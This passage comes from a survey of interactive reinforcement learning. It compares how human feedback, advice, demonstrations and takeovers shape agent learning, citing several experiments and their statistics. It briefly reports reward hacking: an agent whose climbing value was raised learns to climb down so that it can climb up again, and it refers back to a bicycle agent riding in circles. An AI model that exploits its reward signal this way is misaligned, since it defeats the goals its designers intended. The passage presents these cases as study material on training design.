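Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested four of these methods and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Biasing and control sharing again did best on both tasks. Adding the feedback to the reward made no significant difference to pole balancing, even at the best weight they tried. Results fell in between for a method that added the feedback to the action values both when the agent chose an action and when it updated its estimates. Knox and Stone concluded that feedback works better the more directly it affects the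 agent's choices, and worse the more it affects the value updates.

*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example of how changing an agent's estimated values can go wrong. The researchers wanted an agent to climb whenever it was on a ladder, so they raised its estimated value for going up. The agent began climbing down so that it could climb up again, much as the bicycle agent rode in circles.

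In both studies, the trainers finished before the agent began learning from the environment's reward. Knox and Stone also tested a version in which the trainer could step in at any time. The human model's influence grew in states where the trainer had recently given feedback and faded in others, so the agent kept what it had learned there by itself.

Agents trained live from the first episode earned more reward over the whole run than agents whose live training began after 20 or 25 episodes. But the earlier practice still helped. When Knox and Stone compared agents over equally long periods starting with the first training session, the practised agents did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the other. A person who starts training late therefore has no reason to reset the agent. The evidence is thin, since one of the researchers did all the training and each condition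 had only three runs.

### When the teacher makes mistakes

Direct influence over an agent's choices helps less when the teacher is often wrong. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) compared the same four methods in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated teachers whose accuracy and frequency of advice they could set exactly.

In pole balancing, a teacher who gave advice on 1% of steps and was right 80% of the time helped all four methods learn faster than plain Q-learning. Yu and colleagues then had the teacher advise on every step with only 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing because the cart has two moves. All four methods did much worse than plain Q-learning, and control sharing never settled on a policy. At 51% accuracy, adding feedback to the reward was slightly better than plain Q-learning, but the two methods that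 steer the agent's choices still did far worse.

A steered agent carries out a bad suggestion immediately, whereas a learner that receives feedback as reward can average many signals before its behaviour changes much. But reward-based methods can be vulnerable to errors when the signals are too large. When Yu and colleagues made the human reward ten times larger, even a few errors seriously impaired the methods that alter rewards or values.

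Ten volunteers then trained agents in sessions of 1 to 1.5 hours. In a 5 × 5 version of Pac-Man, biasing and control sharing did better than the other two methods, as in Knox and Stone's experiments. In pole balancing, all four methods did only slightly better than plain Q-learning. Yu and colleagues also built a learner that tracks how much reward each method earns and chooses the successful ones more often. It performed best in Pac-Man, and it doesn't require guessing in advance how reliable the trainer will be.

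Advice given early in training was far more useful than advice given late or spread evenly throughout. The study did not try saving advice for important states, which worked slightly better than early advice in Torrey and Taylor's tests.

The volunteers also trained better Pac-Man agents than a simulated teacher with perfect knowledge of one winning strategy. The simulated teacher marked any move outside that strategy as wrong, even if it was part of another winning strategy, while people accepted several good ways to play. Many comparisons of designs rely on simulated teachers, and this result suggests that such comparisons can underestimate as well as overestimate how well people teach.

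### Rating an action or recommending one

People may also be better at giving one kind of input than another. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020), 20 students helped an agent learn Mountain Car. Ten rated the agent's last action as good or bad, and ten recommended its next one. They had half a second per step to respond and could stop when they thought the agent had learned or when they got tired of helping.

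| | Recommending compared with rating | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on which people gave input | More than twice as many | 0.037 |
| Share of available steps on which they did so | Nearly twice as high | 0.11 |
| Accuracy of the input | About twice as high | 0.00000000002 |

Bignold and colleagues conclude that people who recommend actions are willing to help for longer, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. They counted any p-value up to 0.1146 as significant, which is the p-value of one of their questionnaire results. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference in the share of steps is not significant. Most people in both groups were content with how long they had spent.

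The difference in accuracy is too large to be chance, but delay may explain much of it. In Mountain Car, the best move is nearly always to keep accelerating in the direction of travel, so a recommendation that arrives one step late is usually still right. A late rating, however, applies to a different action from the one the person meant to rate, and an untrained agent chooses that action more or less at random from three options.

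Suppose every rating arrives one step late. Praise is then right one time in three and criticism two times in three. The raters gave praise about two-thirds of the time, so their overall accuracy would be

2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or about 44%

even if they judged every action perfectly. TAMER spreads each signal over several earlier steps for this reason. Recommenders made most of their errors in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, which also suggests that delay was to blame. A system that paused for each rating might remove much of the gap.

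Recommending actions also had an advantage because the researchers had explained the solution to everyone beforehand. In a task that people can judge but not perform, they would not know a good action to recommend.

When people know the best action, naming it conveys more information than saying whether the agent's choice was right. Bignold and colleagues calculate that recommending one of eight actions conveys log₂ 8 = 3 bits, compared with at most one bit for a yes or no. If the agent picks among the eight at random, a yes or no conveys only about 0.54 bits on average, because the answer is usually no.

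Bignold and colleagues' results show that recommendations can be easier to give accurately, but not how much faster an agent learns from them. They did not set out to measure how well the agents learned. They cite Griffith and colleagues for the claim that recommendations speed up learning, but the teacher in that study labelled actions "right" or "wrong" instead of recommending them.

### What a person can do in an hour

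The designs also differ greatly in how many inputs the person gives. Suppose the agent runs at ten steps a second, except when it waits for a reviewer. Suppose also that under takeover the person controls 30% of the steps, close to the 32.3% average in the PACT study.

| What the person does | Calculation | Inputs in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Vets every action, at 0.8 seconds each | 3,600 / 0.8 | 4,500 decisions |
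| Takes over for 30% of the steps | 3,600 × 10 × 0.3 | 10,800 corrective actions |
| Rates behaviour every 5 seconds | 3,600 / 5 | 720 ratings |

Takeover seems to be the most productive design and rating the least, but the designs' inputs are too different to compare by count. If 1% of the proposed actions are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 4,455 actions and refuses 45 in the hour. Most of what the agent learns about danger comes from the 45 refusals. The approvals still matter for safety, because the reviewer has to check every action to find the dangerous ones.

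If each takeover lasts three seconds, the 10,800 corrective actions come from 360 takeovers of 30 steps each. Neighbouring steps are often nearly identical, so the agent gets fewer than 10,800 distinct examples. However, an off-policy learner with a reward can also use the 25,200 steps the agent took by itself.

Each rating covers five seconds of behaviour, or 50 steps, so the 720 ratings cover everything the agent did in the hour. However, a single rating doesn't show which of the 50 steps were good or bad, so the agent needs many ratings to learn this.

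How much an input helps also depends on what the agent has already learned. In their Frozen Lake experiments, Dagenais and David also tested a program that had the whole map and rated every square. When its ratings carried no uncertainty, the agent it advised scored 9,900, compared with 9,768 for the agent advised by a person who rated 10% of the squares. Rating the other 90% would have raised the score by little more than 1%.

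Even with equal numbers of inputs, the best kind of feedback can depend on the task. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments and trained a reward model on 10,000 examples of each. Descriptions, which score a group of similar states and actions together, and comparisons between such groups generally gave the best results, but demonstrations were best in a swimming task. Equal numbers of inputs can also take very different amounts of a person's time. At 48 seconds per demonstration and 5 seconds per rating, a person would need about 133 hours to give 10,000 demonstrations and 14 hours to give 10,000 ratings.

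*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can rule out more of the possible reward functions than demonstrations or corrections can. A demonstration shows only that one course of action is at least as good as others from the same starting point, and a correction compares two courses of action that also start in the same place. A person making comparisons can rank any two courses of action, wherever they start. The proof is about what a full set of each kind of feedback can reveal, so it doesn't show that an hour of comparisons teaches more than an hour of corrections.

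### Demonstrations first, then corrections

Many systems use several designs in sequence. HIL-SERL, for example, starts with demonstrations and then relies on takeovers. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such a sequence is better than either part alone.

Four people taught a simulated drone to land within half a metre of the centre of a platform. Each person trained it with demonstrations only, with takeovers only, and with demonstrations for the first half of the episodes and takeovers for the second. They tried each method with 4, 8, 12 and 20 episodes. The drone learned by copying the person's actions, without a reward.

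With eight episodes, combining demonstrations and takeovers led to successful drone landings in 74.75% of tests, compared with 54.00% for demonstrations alone. With 20 episodes, the figures were 90.25% and 76.25%. Takeovers alone did worst because the drone started with a random policy, so the person had little sensible behaviour to correct.

The combination also needed less steering. Over 20 episodes, the person supplied about 1,575 actions on average, 38% fewer than with demonstrations alone. At the drone's rate of 10.5 actions a second, that is two and a half minutes at the joystick instead of four. The person still had to attend all 20 episodes, so the saving in total time was smaller. With only four participants, the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. A plausible explanation for it is that demonstrations teach the drone roughly how to land, and takeovers then supply examples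 from the states where it still goes wrong.

Goecks and colleagues also trained a drone by reinforcement learning without human help. It failed to learn the task in 1,000 episodes when it had to control all four movements. When the researchers held its descent and rotation fixed, leaving two movements to learn, it succeeded every time after about 500 episodes. Simplifying the task can therefore sometimes remove the need for a human teacher.

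Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018), in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, propose a longer sequence that moves from demonstrations to takeovers, then ratings, and finally reinforcement learning without a person. The person gives up some control at each stage. The researchers suggest moving to the next stage when the agent meets a performance target set by the trainer, when progress stops, when the human time available for the stage runs out, or when the agent's actions have a higher estimated advantage than the person's. The last rule relies on a learned reward, so an error in that reward could remove the person too early. The drone experiment tested only demonstrations and takeovers.

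*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also chooses where the person should help. Training begins with 100 demonstrations for each real-world robot task. The robot then practises in rounds of 50 or 100 supervised episodes, and the system retrains it only between rounds. The person places the objects at the start of each episode and takes over when the robot fails.

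The system first picks starting positions where the robot recently failed, then fills the remaining episodes with positions far from any already tried. In one example, the robot succeeded in 86% of attempts, but 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. It therefore failed about 53% of the time there and less than 1% elsewhere. With evenly spread starting positions, the person would spend three-quarters of the episodes watching a robot that almost never needed help.

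Ankile and colleagues also return to demonstrations when a correction would teach the wrong lesson. If the robot drops an object, the correction shows it how to pick the object up again, so the person finishes the correction, resets the scene and demonstrates the whole task without dropping anything. If the robot is stuck or slightly misaligned, a correction is enough.

A second network learns from every attempt, including failures, and chooses among the actions that the robot's policy proposes. In 2,550 test episodes on three real tasks, the full system succeeded 10 to 34 percentage points more often than HG-DAgger. Both the choice of starting positions and the second network contributed to this gain. During training, the robot and the person together completed 98% of the episodes, so the robot could do useful work while it learned.

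Ankile and colleagues found another possible reason for HIL-SERL's low scores as a baseline. On a simulated task, HIL-SERL scored 94% when the starting positions varied little and 2% when they varied widely. Human takeovers made little difference in the harder version, since HIL-SERL's underlying learning algorithm scored 0% without them.

### When control slows learning and when it speeds it up

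A person can both keep control and speed up learning by preventing experiences that the agent doesn't need, such as the wrong drop-offs that Abel and colleagues' reviewer blocked in Taxi. On a real robot, preventing a collision can also save hours of repairs.

The two conflict when the person is slower than the agent. In the hourly example above, a vetted agent takes only an eighth of the steps it could take alone. Human vetting therefore shortens training only if the agent then needs less than an eighth as many steps to learn. A Blocker or shield avoids this delay.

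They also conflict when the person prevents experiences that the agent does need. An overcautious reviewer can permanently rule out the best route if it involves an action that looks dangerous but isn't.

Human involvement sometimes makes learning steadier without improving the agent's performance. In a preliminary study of an Atari game, Yau and colleagues found that the learner still converged and the system became more stable, but average scores were about the same as with plain Q-learning. The added stability may justify the person's time on a machine that can break, but in a game where failures do no harm, a designer who cares only about the final score could leave the person out.
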